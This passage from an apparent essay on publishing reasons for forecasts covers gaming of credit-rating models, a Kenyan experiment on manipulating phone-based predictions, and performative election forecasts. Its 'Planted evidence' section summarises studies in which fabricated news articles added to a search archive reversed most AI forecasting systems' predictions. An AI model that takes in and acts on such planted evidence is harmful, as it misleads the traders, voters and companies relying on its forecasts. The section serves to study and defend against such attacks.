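The agencies published their models partly in response to complaints about secrecy. Morgenson and Story (2010) report in *Rating Agency Data Aided Wall Street in Mortgage Deals* that the agencies also did not want a weak rating to surprise issuers. S&P gave arrangers its CDO software for free, so they could test a deal before the agency's analysts saw it.

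Suppose a model considers a borrower's credit score but not whether the lender checked the borrower's income. The arranger can choose from three kinds of loan:

| Loans | Price per $100 of loans | Loss in a severe downturn, according to the model | Loss if the model also considered income checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, income checked | $102 | 15% | 15% |
| Medium score, income checked | $99 | 25% | 25% |
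| Medium score, income not checked | $96 | 25% | 40% |

The arranger wants a $500 million pool with a AAA tranche of $375 million, or 75%. The deal passes if the lower tranches, the other 25%, can absorb the loss the model predicts. All three kinds of loan pass. A pool of the safest would cost $510 million, the next $495 million and the riskiest $480 million, so the arranger buys the riskiest.

In a severe downturn, the pool then loses $200 million. The lower tranches absorb $125 million. The AAA investors, who the model predicted would lose nothing, lose the remaining $75 million, a fifth of their money.

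The software also helped arrangers remove any safety margin. Suppose another deal uses $500 million of the same loans to support a AAA tranche of only $350 million. If the predicted loss is 25%, $467 million of loans is enough, so the arranger can remove $33 million. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that S&P's software calculated this surplus automatically and labeled it "excess collateral". Once the excess is gone, even a small error in the model can leave the AAA tranche with too little protection.

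An arranger without the software could have learned some of this by submitting different versions of a deal. But each rating usually took several weeks, and the agency's analysts would have seen every attempt. With the software, an arranger could privately test as many pools as it liked.

The arranger in the example makes the loans riskier without changing the model's inputs. Former agency employees also told Morgenson and Story about ordinary gaming, in which bankers changed only the inputs. Investors wanted several companies to collect the payments on a pool's mortgages, so some bankers listed different companies even when the same one was doing the work. Others gave the same parts of a CDO two different labels so that the software would treat them as different. Agency staff corrected some of these entries but didn't have time to check them all.

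These accounts come from anonymous former employees, and nobody knows how common the practices were. They would have been easy to get away with, though. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, said that the agency did not verify the loan data it received and relied instead on issuers' promises to buy back any loans they had misdescribed (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010).

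Benmelech and Dlugosz also found that 63% of the CLOs in their sample had one of four combinations of tranches. They attribute this partly to the shared model. But the deals resembled each other in ways that did not improve their ratings. For example, many limited certain risky assets to 5% of the pool, although exceeding that limit brought no extra ratings penalty. Investors probably preferred familiar deals, so the similarity is only weak evidence of gaming.

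### Whether disclosure or payment did more harm

Arrangers had the agencies' software and also chose which agency to pay, so the effects of disclosure and payment are hard to separate. The Senate subcommittee's emails show that some arrangers could ask the agency to relax its standards instead of designing deals to exploit its model. A Citigroup banker wrote to S&P in 2006 about a deal that might not pass a new version of the CDO model, and said he "will ask for an exception if we fail". A UBS banker warned that stricter mortgage ratings might force the bank to use only Moody's and Fitch. A Morgan Stanley banker wanted a period in which S&P would accept a pass from either the old model or the new one.

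An S&P analyst wrote that one UBS deal was failing by a hundredth of a percentage point, although a colleague had "tried a lot of ways" to make it pass. A day later the analysts found an error in their calculations that had counted against the deal, and it passed. Within six months, Moody's had downgraded all but one of the deal's securities to junk, and by 2010 S&P had rated every tranche D. Correcting a real error is reasonable, but analysts who look for errors only when a deal fails will mostly find errors that counted against it.

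*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of one agency's main model. The agency often made the AAA tranche larger than the model supported, which suggests that gaming the model was not the whole problem. Griffin and Tang's 2009 working paper reports that the AAA tranche averaged 75.5% of a deal, while the model supported 63.4%. The agency added the most to the AAA share of deals that did worst in the model. In the lowest fifth, the model supported a AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points.

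This comparison may exaggerate the agency's generosity. It assumes that a AAA tranche that has to survive a 41% default rate can make up only 59% of the deal. But lenders usually recover part of a defaulted loan, and the other loans keep paying interest. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, the median AAA tranche made up 73% of its deal, and arrangers calculated that the typical one could survive a default rate of 48.5%. Griffin and Tang found that deals with more spare protection of this kind did not receive larger adjustments, which counts against the innocent explanation. More importantly, they found that deals with larger adjustments were more likely to be downgraded later, even among deals of the same type and year.

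They also found that the agency did not follow its published standards. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only the agency's published default standard for AA, one grade lower. The agency then began applying the published AAA standard to new deals, but kept using the looser one when it reviewed old deals. The published standards were like an unfaithful rationale, because an investor could have studied them carefully and still been wrong about how the agency reached its ratings.

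A comparison within a single agency suggests more directly that payment influenced ratings. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared the department that issued new ratings with the one that monitored existing ones. The two had different financial incentives, and the one issuing new ratings made more favourable assumptions. Deals that benefited from those assumptions were more likely to be downgraded.

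Payment can't explain everything, though, because companies also pay for the ratings on their ordinary bonds. Between 1997 and 2007, 84.1% of rated CDO debt by value was AAA, compared with 11.6% of company bonds. Part of that difference is legitimate, since the lower tranches protect the top one. But an arranger can also swap loans in and out of a pool until it passes the rating model, which is easier than redesigning a carmaker's business to suit one.

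Errors in the models also did a lot of damage. By July 2009, agencies had downgraded 78.6% of the AAA tranches in Griffin and Tang's sample that came from CDOs made mostly of mortgage-backed securities, but only 30.0% of those from CLOs. Arrangers had the agencies' software and paid for the ratings in both cases, but the agencies knew much less about the new kinds of mortgage, many of which had never been through a fall in house prices, than about the corporate loans in CLOs.

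Sharing the model made these errors more harmful because arrangers could look for loans whose risk it underestimated. The way the agencies were paid and their market power gave them little reason to fix the model. Raiter testified that by early 2004, S&P's analysts had studied about 2.8 million loans and found signs that their current model underestimated the risk of some mortgages. S&P did not adjust the model until March 2005, and as far as Raiter knew, it never introduced a version based on the larger dataset. His group already had at least 92% of the market, and management refused to fund the work.

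Disclosure also let outsiders catch mistakes. In March 2006 an investment manager wrote to S&P about a mistake in its new CDO model. The model assumed that two companies in different local industries were slightly correlated, but that two in the same local industry were not correlated at all, which makes no sense. Someone at S&P had already noticed it, and the agency had decided to leave it until the next update. The manager had found a real error, as Bright Line Watch's specialists did with the democracy forecasts, but S&P was slower to act than Metaculus.

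Published methods also limited how far agencies could go to please their clients. In October 2007, a senior Moody's official wrote that such methods put "boundaries on rating committee discretion", but admitted that these left plenty of room for market pressure. Keeping the methods secret would have made it harder for arrangers to exploit them, but agencies could then have departed from them more easily.

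Access to an AI forecasting system is the equivalent of the rating agencies' software. A published rationale shows roughly what mattered to one forecast, but someone who can run the system repeatedly can test how any change affects the result. FutureSearch already sells that access. Withholding the rationale would do little to stop a project's managers from gaming the forecast. At the $8 that the colds forecast cost, they could test fifty versions of the project's roadmap for $400 and publish the one that produced the highest chance of success.

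### What agencies must now explain

In 2006 Congress gave the SEC power to oversee rating agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of their methods. After the crisis, regulators relied heavily on disclosure. Following the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC expanded its Rule 17g-7, which since June 2015 has required agencies to publish a form with each rating. The form covers the rating's method, main assumptions, data quality and limits. Agencies must also identify up to five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they proved wrong, and use examples to show how each one matters.

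FutureSearch's rationale for its colds forecast has no such list. Publishing one could help someone who wants to game a forecast, but much less than software that calculates the result of any change would.

Under Rule 17g-5, an arranger that hires an agency to rate a pool of debt must agree to put everything it gives that agency on a password-protected website, where other registered agencies can use it to produce their own ratings. The rule also prohibits an agency from rating a deal if the agency advised the arranger on the deal's structure. Limited access like that provided by the website could suit AI forecasts that use confidential information. A company could share its inputs with a few competing forecasters, who could check the result without making the information public.

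The European Union's regulation requires agencies to publish their methods, models and key assumptions, and to explain the main reasons for each rating. Agencies must also show the issuer the rating and these reasons at least a full working day before publication, so that the issuer can point out factual errors. An AI company could give the same notice to the subjects of important forecasts. The subject might spot an omission that an ordinary reader would miss, but could also pressure the company to change the forecast. Publishing any changes made during the notice period would make such pressure easier to detect.

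*The Information Value of Credit Rating Action Reports* (Agarwal, Chen and Zhang, 2016) measured how positive or negative the language in the reports was and found that share prices responded to it in addition to the change in rating. This is some of the clearest evidence from financial markets that published reasons can matter separately from the forecast they explain. Investors may have reacted to new facts in the reports, or they may have taken gloomy language as a hint that the agency would soon downgrade the company again, and the paper doesn't show which. Tone would be a less useful hint in AI forecasts, since a language model's tone may reflect only its training or its prompt.

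Making agencies more responsible for their ratings may also have made the ratings worse. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that agencies gave company bonds lower ratings after the act. They also issued more false warnings, meaning junk ratings for bonds that did not default in the following year. Markets reacted less to downgrades, presumably because investors thought they were less informative. The researchers think the agencies were protecting their reputations, and found stronger effects in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

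This study is sometimes relevant to arguments about transparency, but it provides almost no evidence about written reasons because it appeared before the expanded form became compulsory. The act also increased the agencies' legal liability, which is a more likely reason for their caution. An AI company might respond the same way if people could sue it for failing to predict a disaster but not for predicting one that never happened. Its probabilities for disasters would then be too high, and it would probably write its rationales to justify them.

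More recent evidence suggests that disclosure has not removed the conflict of interest. Some company loans charge a higher interest rate if the borrower's rating falls. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) found that agencies downgrade these borrowers later and less often when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs. The effect is stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients, and legal settlements between the agencies and the US government did not end it. The banks that made the loans accounted for this bias in their pricing, but investors who later bought the loans did so less fully. Experienced readers can sometimes correct for a forecaster's incentives, but others may not know they need to.

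### When a downgrade causes the default

An agency could have a better reason to delay a downgrade, which is that the downgrade might ruin the company. Manso studied this problem in *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (2013), using a mathematical model in which ratings affect whether borrowers survive.

Suppose a company pays $6 million a year in interest with an investment-grade rating and $12 million with a junk rating. It has a 2% chance of earning less than $6 million this year and a 15% chance of earning less than $12 million. The agency gives an investment-grade rating to any company whose chance of missing a payment is below 5%.

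| Rating | Interest due | Chance of missing a payment | Is the rating accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | $6 million | 2% | Yes |
| Junk | $12 million | 15% | Yes |

Either rating becomes accurate once the company's lenders react to it, so an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other. Manso argues that agencies should also consider how a rating affects the borrower's chance of survival. Here that means choosing the investment-grade rating, which is much less harmful.

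If business gets slightly worse and the chance of earning less than $6 million rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, the investment-grade rating is no longer accurate, so the agency downgrades the company. The company's interest doubles, and its chance of missing a payment might jump to 20%. Manso shows that a small shock can cause a downgrade of several grades, or even immediate default, although the agency has done nothing wrong. More competition between agencies can make this worse. If one agency's downgrade is enough to raise the interest, the others will have to downgrade the company too to keep their ratings accurate.

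The insurer AIG came close to this kind of collapse in 2008. It had sold contracts promising to cover losses on CDOs, including many backed by mortgages. Many of these contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security if the CDOs lost value or its own rating fell. On 15 September, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three agencies downgraded AIG. The company estimated that the downgrades would require it to find more than $20 billion at short notice. It could not raise the money, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

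AIG was already in serious trouble before the downgrades, because the CDOs had been losing value for months and it was losing cash in another part of its business. The downgrades left it almost no time to solve these problems. But the agencies could hardly have kept AIG's rating high, because investors would then have continued to lend to a company that was running out of money.

A written explanation could not have stopped the demands for cash, because the contracts depended on AIG's rating, not the reasons for it. Evidence from companies whose governments were downgraded suggests that this problem is general. Agencies have often refused to rate a company above its government, so a strong company could be downgraded just because its government was. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* studies these downgrades and reports that the companies reduced their investment and borrowing. Anyone who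 read the explanation could see that the agency had found nothing new wrong with the company, but its borrowing costs still rose.

Explanations have more influence over lenders who can choose how to respond. In the example above, suppose the agency says it expects the company to struggle mainly because its interest is about to double. If the company has only one lender, that bank could waive the extra interest, because it may prefer a 5% chance of a missed payment to a 20% chance. The explanation would then reduce the risk of default.

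The same explanation could make things worse for a company with hundreds of short-term lenders. Each would learn that the company can survive only if the others keep lending, and would have a reason to pull out first. A downgrade without the explanation might frighten fewer of them. Whether publishing the reasons helps therefore depends partly on whether the readers can coordinate, which the forecaster may be able to find out in advance.

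Weakening the link between a rating and its automatic consequences would be more reliable. The Dodd-Frank Act required American regulators to remove references to credit ratings from many of their rules, although private contracts can still use them. AI forecasts don't yet have automatic consequences like these. If lenders or insurers begin to write forecasts into contracts, a forecasting company could publish a separate probability for each likely response, such as a 5% chance of default if the lenders keep their current terms and 20% if they raise the interest rate. A single probability would hide that most of the risk comes from the lenders' own decision.

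## How people in Kenya adapted to a published algorithm

The arrangers who gamed credit ratings were professionals who had the agencies' own software. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested whether ordinary people could game a prediction, and how much knowing the rule behind it mattered. They built a smartphone app, which 1,557 people in Nairobi installed. It recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, such as how many texts they sent and how long their calls lasted. Many Kenyan lenders use similar data to decide who gets a loan.

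In the first stage, the researchers paid people to change one habit at a time, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each call they received. This showed how easily people could change each habit. In the second stage, around the end of 2019, payments depended on what the app predicted about people from their phone use. One version offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for appearing to have a high income. Others rewarded people for seeming intelligent, married or good with technology.

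Each prediction came from a formula that used at most three habits. The researchers randomly assigned people to an ordinary formula or to a "robust" one designed to account for manipulation. They also randomly chose who could see the formula. Some people knew only what the app was meant to predict. Others also saw the payment for each call or text, with a calculator that showed how much they would earn with different habits.

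The ordinary formula for income paid 0.6 cents for each call a person made and deducted 0.4 cents for each text they sent. People who saw it made about 14 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts than in normal weeks. People who didn't see it made about 5 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts, which would have lowered their pay. None of these changes was statistically significant. The pattern was clearer across all the formulas, where 75.4% of the estimated changes went in the direction the formula rewarded when people could see it, and 61.4% went in the opposite direction when they couldn't.

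The table shows the typical error in dollars, which is the gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid based on their true characteristics.

| | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the ordinary formula's error by 23% and the robust formula's by 11%. The researchers report 9.3% for the robust formula because they compared its disclosed version with the secret ordinary formula.

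The exact percentages are uncertain. A 2023 draft of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, gave 17% and 6%. According to Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 online appendix, the researchers preferred to test characteristics for which the two formulas differed substantially, and these were probably easier to game than most. Even before anyone gamed the formulas, phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence scores, so a more accurate forecaster could lose more accuracy.

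### Why easily faked signals lose value

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem as a game with two moves. First, someone publishes a rule for sorting people. Then each person changes their behaviour if they would gain more than they lose by doing so. The rule's author wants to sort people by what they were like before they changed anything.

Suppose people who send at least 50 texts a week usually repay their debts, and a lender announces that it will lend to anyone who sends that many. A loan is worth just over $5 to each applicant and every extra text costs 25 cents, so applicants will send up to 20 extra texts to qualify. Everyone who normally sends 30 or more then gets a loan. The lender can prevent this by raising the requirement to 70. People who normally send 50 will add 20 texts to reach it, but people who normally send fewer would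 have to spend more than the loan is worth. The lender then gets the borrowers it wanted, though many of them have to pay for texts they don't need.

This solution fails if some people can fake texts more cheaply than others. Suppose half the applicants have a phone plan that charges only 5 cents per text. They can afford to fake 100 texts, so all of them can reach 70, even those who normally send none. A requirement of 150 would sort the applicants on this plan correctly, but it would exclude anyone on the expensive plan who normally sends fewer than 130. If texts cost ten times as much on both plans, people could fake only 10 on the cheaper plan and 2 on the other, and a requirement of 60 would cause few mistakes. Signals that are cheap to fake therefore become much less useful once people know the rule.

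Björkegren and colleagues estimate that Kenyan participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their habits twice as easily as those at the 10th. They also assume that each further change is harder than the last, so changing a habit by n units costs ½cn², where c is larger for habits that are harder to change. Someone who earns b for each unit of change does best by changing the habit by b ÷ c units.

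The estimate of c was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. The ordinary income formula deducted 0.395 cents per text, so the model predicts that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts. The same formula paid 0.625 cents per call, which should produce only about one extra call. The measured increase of 14 calls is too imprecise to contradict this. The robust formula cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, which lowers the predicted change to about three texts, but kept most of the payment for calls.

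The simpler approach of dropping every easily faked habit made predictions worse in some of the researchers' simulations, because those habits still contained useful information. An AI forecasting system would have the same problem if it ignored all press releases, so it should probably give a company's press release some weight and its audited accounts more.

However, designing the best possible rule may not be practical. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that work under certain assumptions about how hard it is for people to change what the rule measures. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can always find even a rule that no small change would improve.

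### Whether secrecy works better

The lender could keep its rule secret, but applicants would still try to guess it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that wrong guesses can make a secret rule less accurate than a published one. Suppose the lender secretly requires 70 texts because it expects good borrowers to add 20. A good borrower who normally sends 55 hears from friends that 60 is enough, sends 60 and doesn't get the loan.

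The paper calls the resulting increase in errors the "price of opacity". Suppose a published rule misjudges 5% of people, and keeping it secret would change the result for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 7 must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises to at least 7%. Secrecy always increases errors if it changes the results of more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudges.

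In Kenya, both formulas were more accurate when people couldn't see them, even though people often seem to have guessed wrong about how they worked. But the formulas were unusually easy to keep secret in this experiment, because the stage that used them lasted only about eight weeks, and nobody who had seen a formula for income, for example, later faced a secret one for income.

Real lenders have found it harder to keep their algorithms secret. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a lender's app with 30 SIM cards. Once he had worked out which applications it approved, he took $30,000 in a day. Anyone who buys access to an AI forecasting system could test it in the same way.

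Companies often respond to gaming by retraining their models on newer data. In simulations based on the Kenyan results, retraining performed almost as well as the robust formula after about four rounds, but then got worse. Each new formula relied on people continuing to behave as they had under the previous one.

### What many rationales reveal together

A rationale for one forecast reveals much less than a formula does. The project's managers can learn from FutureSearch's explanation of its colds forecast that their roadmap counted against them, but not how much a better roadmap would raise the forecast above 7%.

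A large collection of rationales could fill in such gaps. Each Kenyan formula had up to four unknown numbers: a fixed amount and payments for up to three habits. Four people with different habits could usually have worked out these numbers by comparing their phone records and payments, as long as they knew which habits counted. Without knowing that, they would have had more than 1,000 habits to consider and might have needed more than 1,000 people. Publishing many results can therefore reveal a rule even without reasons, but far fewer results are needed when reasons are included.

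AI forecasting systems don't have a fixed formula, and their answers vary from run to run, so outsiders could only approximate how they weigh evidence. But suppose a system publishes hundreds of forecasts about which companies will go bankrupt, and its rationales often treat job advertisements as a sign of health. A struggling company could then advertise jobs it doesn't intend to fill. This risk is greatest for a long series of similar forecasts, because someone who wants to influence a one-off question has much less to learn from.

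### Planted evidence

Anyone with a stake in the outcome, such as a trader or a campaign, could also try to change a forecast by publishing false information for the system to find. A source list might help them by showing which websites the system reads, but attackers in two tests from 2026 did a lot of damage without one.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested an attacker who knew only the forecasting question, by adding a fabricated news article to the archive that each forecasting system searched. When simple systems read the article, they reversed 74% of the forecasts that had contradicted it on prediction-market questions, and 82% on stock-market questions. Genuine articles changed forecasts only about a third as often.

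More sophisticated systems were more likely to find the article because they search more thoroughly. The researchers rebuilt two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and one from the AI company xAI, from published descriptions. Both found the article in about 90% of runs. On political questions, they reversed 63% and 74% of the forecasts that had disagreed with the article, compared with 22% and 26% on sports questions. These rates may be lower for the live systems, since a false article is probably harder to find on the open web than in a small archive.

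*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested small open-weight models on 500 already resolved questions. One false article moved 56% of the eligible forecasts across the 50% line, compared with about 12% when the researchers reran the system without any false articles. The effect was almost the same whether the false articles were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. A person looking at a source list might discount the obscure website more than the models did.

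Publishing the rationale could have helped to expose these attacks, and hiding the source list would not have stopped them. Zhang and Stadie found that the invented event was the stated reason for 95% of a simple system's forecasts, and for about 80% of the individual forecasts that went into the two larger systems' combined forecasts. Only 4% to 6% of these rationales contained any doubt about whether the event was real. A reader who knew the subject could have seen which event the forecast depended on and checked whether anyone else had reported it.

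Someone who saw only the probability would not have had this clue. The system's accuracy record would not have shown the problem either, because average accuracy barely changed. The false articles made forecasts worse when they supported the wrong outcome but better when they happened to support the right one.

Rationales can also contain doubts that the published probability doesn't reflect. In 29% of the attacked runs, the model that reviewed the AIA system's forecasts wrote that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the system used the reviewing model's forecast only when that model's confidence was high, which was rare, so these doubts usually didn't affect the published probability.

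Automatic checks are not yet a good substitute for readers. When Zhang and Stadie asked models whether individual passages were fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the false ones but also 46% of the genuine ones. The strongest combination of defences they tested discarded 39% of the genuine news and still failed against a more determined attacker.

A search for attacks on AI forecasting systems in 2025 and 2026 found no documented cases, though a successful attack could easily go unnoticed. The closest example is from August 2026, when a 21-year-old released fake election polls under the name of an invented company. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that several news organisations treated the polls as real, and that the mayor of Los Angeles promoted one that showed her ahead. The 21-year-old called the polls a social experiment,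 and there was no sign that he had bet on the races. Kalshi said its markets barely reacted because traders lose money when they act on bad information. Kalshi has a commercial interest in saying so, and even if it is right, AI systems don't lose money when they rely on bad information.

Readers can catch some false evidence by following its links. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* describes AI-written timelines on the prediction market that cited nonexistent Associated Press articles, including one that supposedly reported Pete Buttigieg's withdrawal from the 2028 presidential race. A planted article is harder to spot because its link works, so the reader has to notice that no reliable outlet has reported the same event.

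Fear of manipulation can do harm even when there is none. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers who merely suspected manipulation relied too little on market prices and made worse decisions. A source list would at least let users of AI forecasts check their suspicions before dismissing a forecast.

Rerunning a forecast without one of its facts can test whether a stated reason mattered, and it would also help here. Whenever only one report mentions an important event, the company could publish the probability with and without that report.

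## How election forecasts can change elections

Even an honest forecast based on genuine evidence can become wrong because people read it. If a candidate's supporters see a 90% chance of victory and stay at home, the chance falls below 90%. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, because publishing the forecast changes the chance of what it predicts. Central-bank statements and credit downgrades can have the same effect, but elections are easier to study with experiments in which researchers show people a probability and see what they do.

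### What voters make of a win probability

In 2016 the main forecasters gave Hillary Clinton between a 70% and a 99% chance of becoming president. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested whether forecasts like these could discourage people from voting.

In the first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race in which candidate A shared most of their views. Some saw A's projected share of the vote, some saw A's chance of winning, and some saw both. Both numbers can come from the same polls. For example, if polling errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, a candidate with a projected 55% of the vote has an 87% chance of winning. The table shows what people believed after seeing one of these two numbers.

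| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw that candidate A had an 87% chance of winning expected a landslide. But they put A's chance of winning far below 87%, and the estimates from people who saw only the vote share were even further off. Many participants didn't distinguish vote share from the chance of winning, and 38% gave the same number for both.

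Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said the experiment showed that people are underconfident when they see probabilities, and that this contradicted the paper's main argument. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and saw no evidence of underconfidence. The drop from 87% to 69.9% supports Silver on that point, but it doesn't refute the paper, because people can doubt that a candidate will win and still expect any win to be large. The experiment can't show which belief decides whether they vote.

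The comparison was also slightly unfair to the vote-share format. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a two-point margin of error, which would make a candidate on 55% almost certain to win rather than 87% likely. The margin didn't change people's answers, which suggests that few readers know how to use one.

In a later experiment, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues showed 2,934 voters different versions of a real forecast by *The Economist* just before the 2022 French presidential election (*The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, 2025). Voters tended to overestimate Emmanuel Macron's first-round vote. Seeing only his projected share lowered their estimates by nearly five percentage points, while seeing only his probability of reaching the second round raised them by about as much. When people saw both numbers, the effects cancelled out, but those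 people were better at naming the two candidates who would go through. An AI company that publishes election forecasts should show the share and the probability together.

### Whether fewer people vote

In their second experiment, Westwood and colleagues gave 1,171 people $15 each to play a voting game, assigning them to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and made the player's team more likely to win. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's projected vote share and its probability of winning, both of which the researchers had picked at random.

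Compared with an even race, a win probability 20 points away from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. The vote share had no detectable effect, but it never differed from 50% by more than 10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed one. The estimated effects were similar for each point away from 50%, at 0.17 percentage points for the win probability and 0.13 for the vote share.

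Players seem to have judged only roughly whether their vote might matter, as many real voters probably do. They did not calculate whether voting was worth the money. Casting the deciding vote would turn a $2 loss into a $2 gain, so paying $1 to vote makes sense only if the chance of casting that vote is above 25%. In a follow-up, telling players that their group had about 32 members or about 512 made no difference.

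The researchers found no sign that likely winners and likely losers reacted differently. A forecast could therefore lower turnout without changing the result, unless one side's supporters pay more attention to it. Westwood and colleagues argue that this happened in 2016, when the sites that published probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences.

A forecast would change the election result much less than it changes an individual reader's likelihood of voting. Suppose a state is evenly split between candidates A and B, and 60% of each side normally votes. If 30% of A's supporters and 20% of B's see a forecast that lowers their turnout by 3.4 points, A's turnout falls to 58.98% and B's to 59.32%. A would then lose by about 0.3 percentage points. For comparison, Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by 0.7 in 2016.

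Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that probabilities give people more extreme beliefs than vote shares do, but Urminsky doubts that this matters in practice. He argues that people misread the forecast only slightly in a close race, and that an enormous number of them would have to stay at home to change the result of a lopsided one. His argument depends on the forecast being right about how close the race is, and in 2016 many forecasters were very confident about a race that turned out to be extremely close.

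In four studies with 854 participants, Urminsky and Shen also found no significant effect on whether people said they would vote. Westwood and colleagues found no significant effect in their first experiment either, but 93% of its participants said they would vote, which left little room for an effect.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) sent people polls that showed either a close race or a comfortable lead. The polls changed people's beliefs about the race, but their turnout did not depend on those beliefs. A much larger trial during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. How the message arrives may explain some of the disagreement. Westwood and colleagues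 note that earlier trials found effects from telephone calls about a close race but not from postcards, which people may not have read.

French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland were public, which lowered their turnout by 12 percentage points. An exit poll leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast does, so a forecast would probably have a smaller effect.

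Gelman concluded that he didn't know whether probabilities could swing an election, and that still seems right. A small drop in turnout is plausible, but the best evidence for it comes from a game. In the trials in real elections, researchers told people how close the race was but didn't give them a probability of winning.

A forecast could matter more by influencing a few powerful readers. Shortly before the 2016 election, James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress that he was reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later said he had been certain she would win. Westwood and colleagues also cite reports that the Obama administration responded mildly to Russian interference partly because it expected her to win.

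Traders can react to a forecast within minutes. On the night of the 2018 midterms, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House because of an error in how it interpreted partial vote counts. Their odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on American government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. A sentence explaining that the change came from partial counts might have stopped some traders from acting on it.

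Before the 2026 midterms, officials worried about prediction markets. *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026) describes fears that long odds would keep a candidate's supporters at home, and that rich partisans would bid up their favourite's price to attract donors. Kalshi replied that other traders would quickly correct a manipulated price. That doesn't answer the worry about turnout, because an accurate price can discourage voters just as much as a manipulated one.

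Published odds can also affect whether people accept a result. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June, online influencers accused officials of cheating the Republican Spencer Pratt out of a place in the runoff, because market odds had favoured him to finish second. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) reports a survey in which over a third of likely voters said that a result contradicting the odds would make them trust the election less. A candidate with a 70% chance of winning should lose three times in ten. A published rationale can explain how the favourite might lose, which a price alone can't, and readers who have already seen a plausible explanation may be slower to suspect fraud.

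### When an accurate public forecast exists

One reader of Gelman's post suggested that forecasters allow for the effect of publication when they choose the number they publish. Economists have long disagreed about whether this is possible. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the argument to Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would react to them.

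Let g(p) be the event's true chance once a forecaster has announced the probability p. The forecast is accurate if p = g(p), that is, if p is a fixed point of g.

Suppose an outsider's donors and volunteers follow the forecasts, so that a higher number helps the campaign:

g(p) = 0.05 + 0.8p

If announcing a forecast of p makes the true chance 0.05 + 0.8p, the forecast is accurate only when the two are equal, at p = 25%. If the forecaster announces 10%, the true chance becomes 13%. Announcing 13% raises it to 15.4%, and each further correction closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 25%.

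Now suppose a favourite's supporters become complacent when the number is high:

g(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes a candidate's true chance of winning 0.6 − 0.5p. The forecast is accurate when p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. Announcing 60% makes the true chance 30%, announcing 30% makes it 45%, and announcing 45% makes it 37.5%. If the forecaster keeps announcing each new chance, the forecasts overshoot 40% by less each time and converge on it.

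In 1954 Herbert Simon studied this problem for elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied it for prices. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both studies found that an accurate public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast continuously, without sudden jumps.

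A graph shows why this works for probabilities. With p on the horizontal axis and g(p) on the vertical axis, the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve can't start below the diagonal at p = 0 or end above it at p = 1, because a probability can't be less than 0 or more than 1. If the curve is unbroken, it has to touch the diagonal somewhere.

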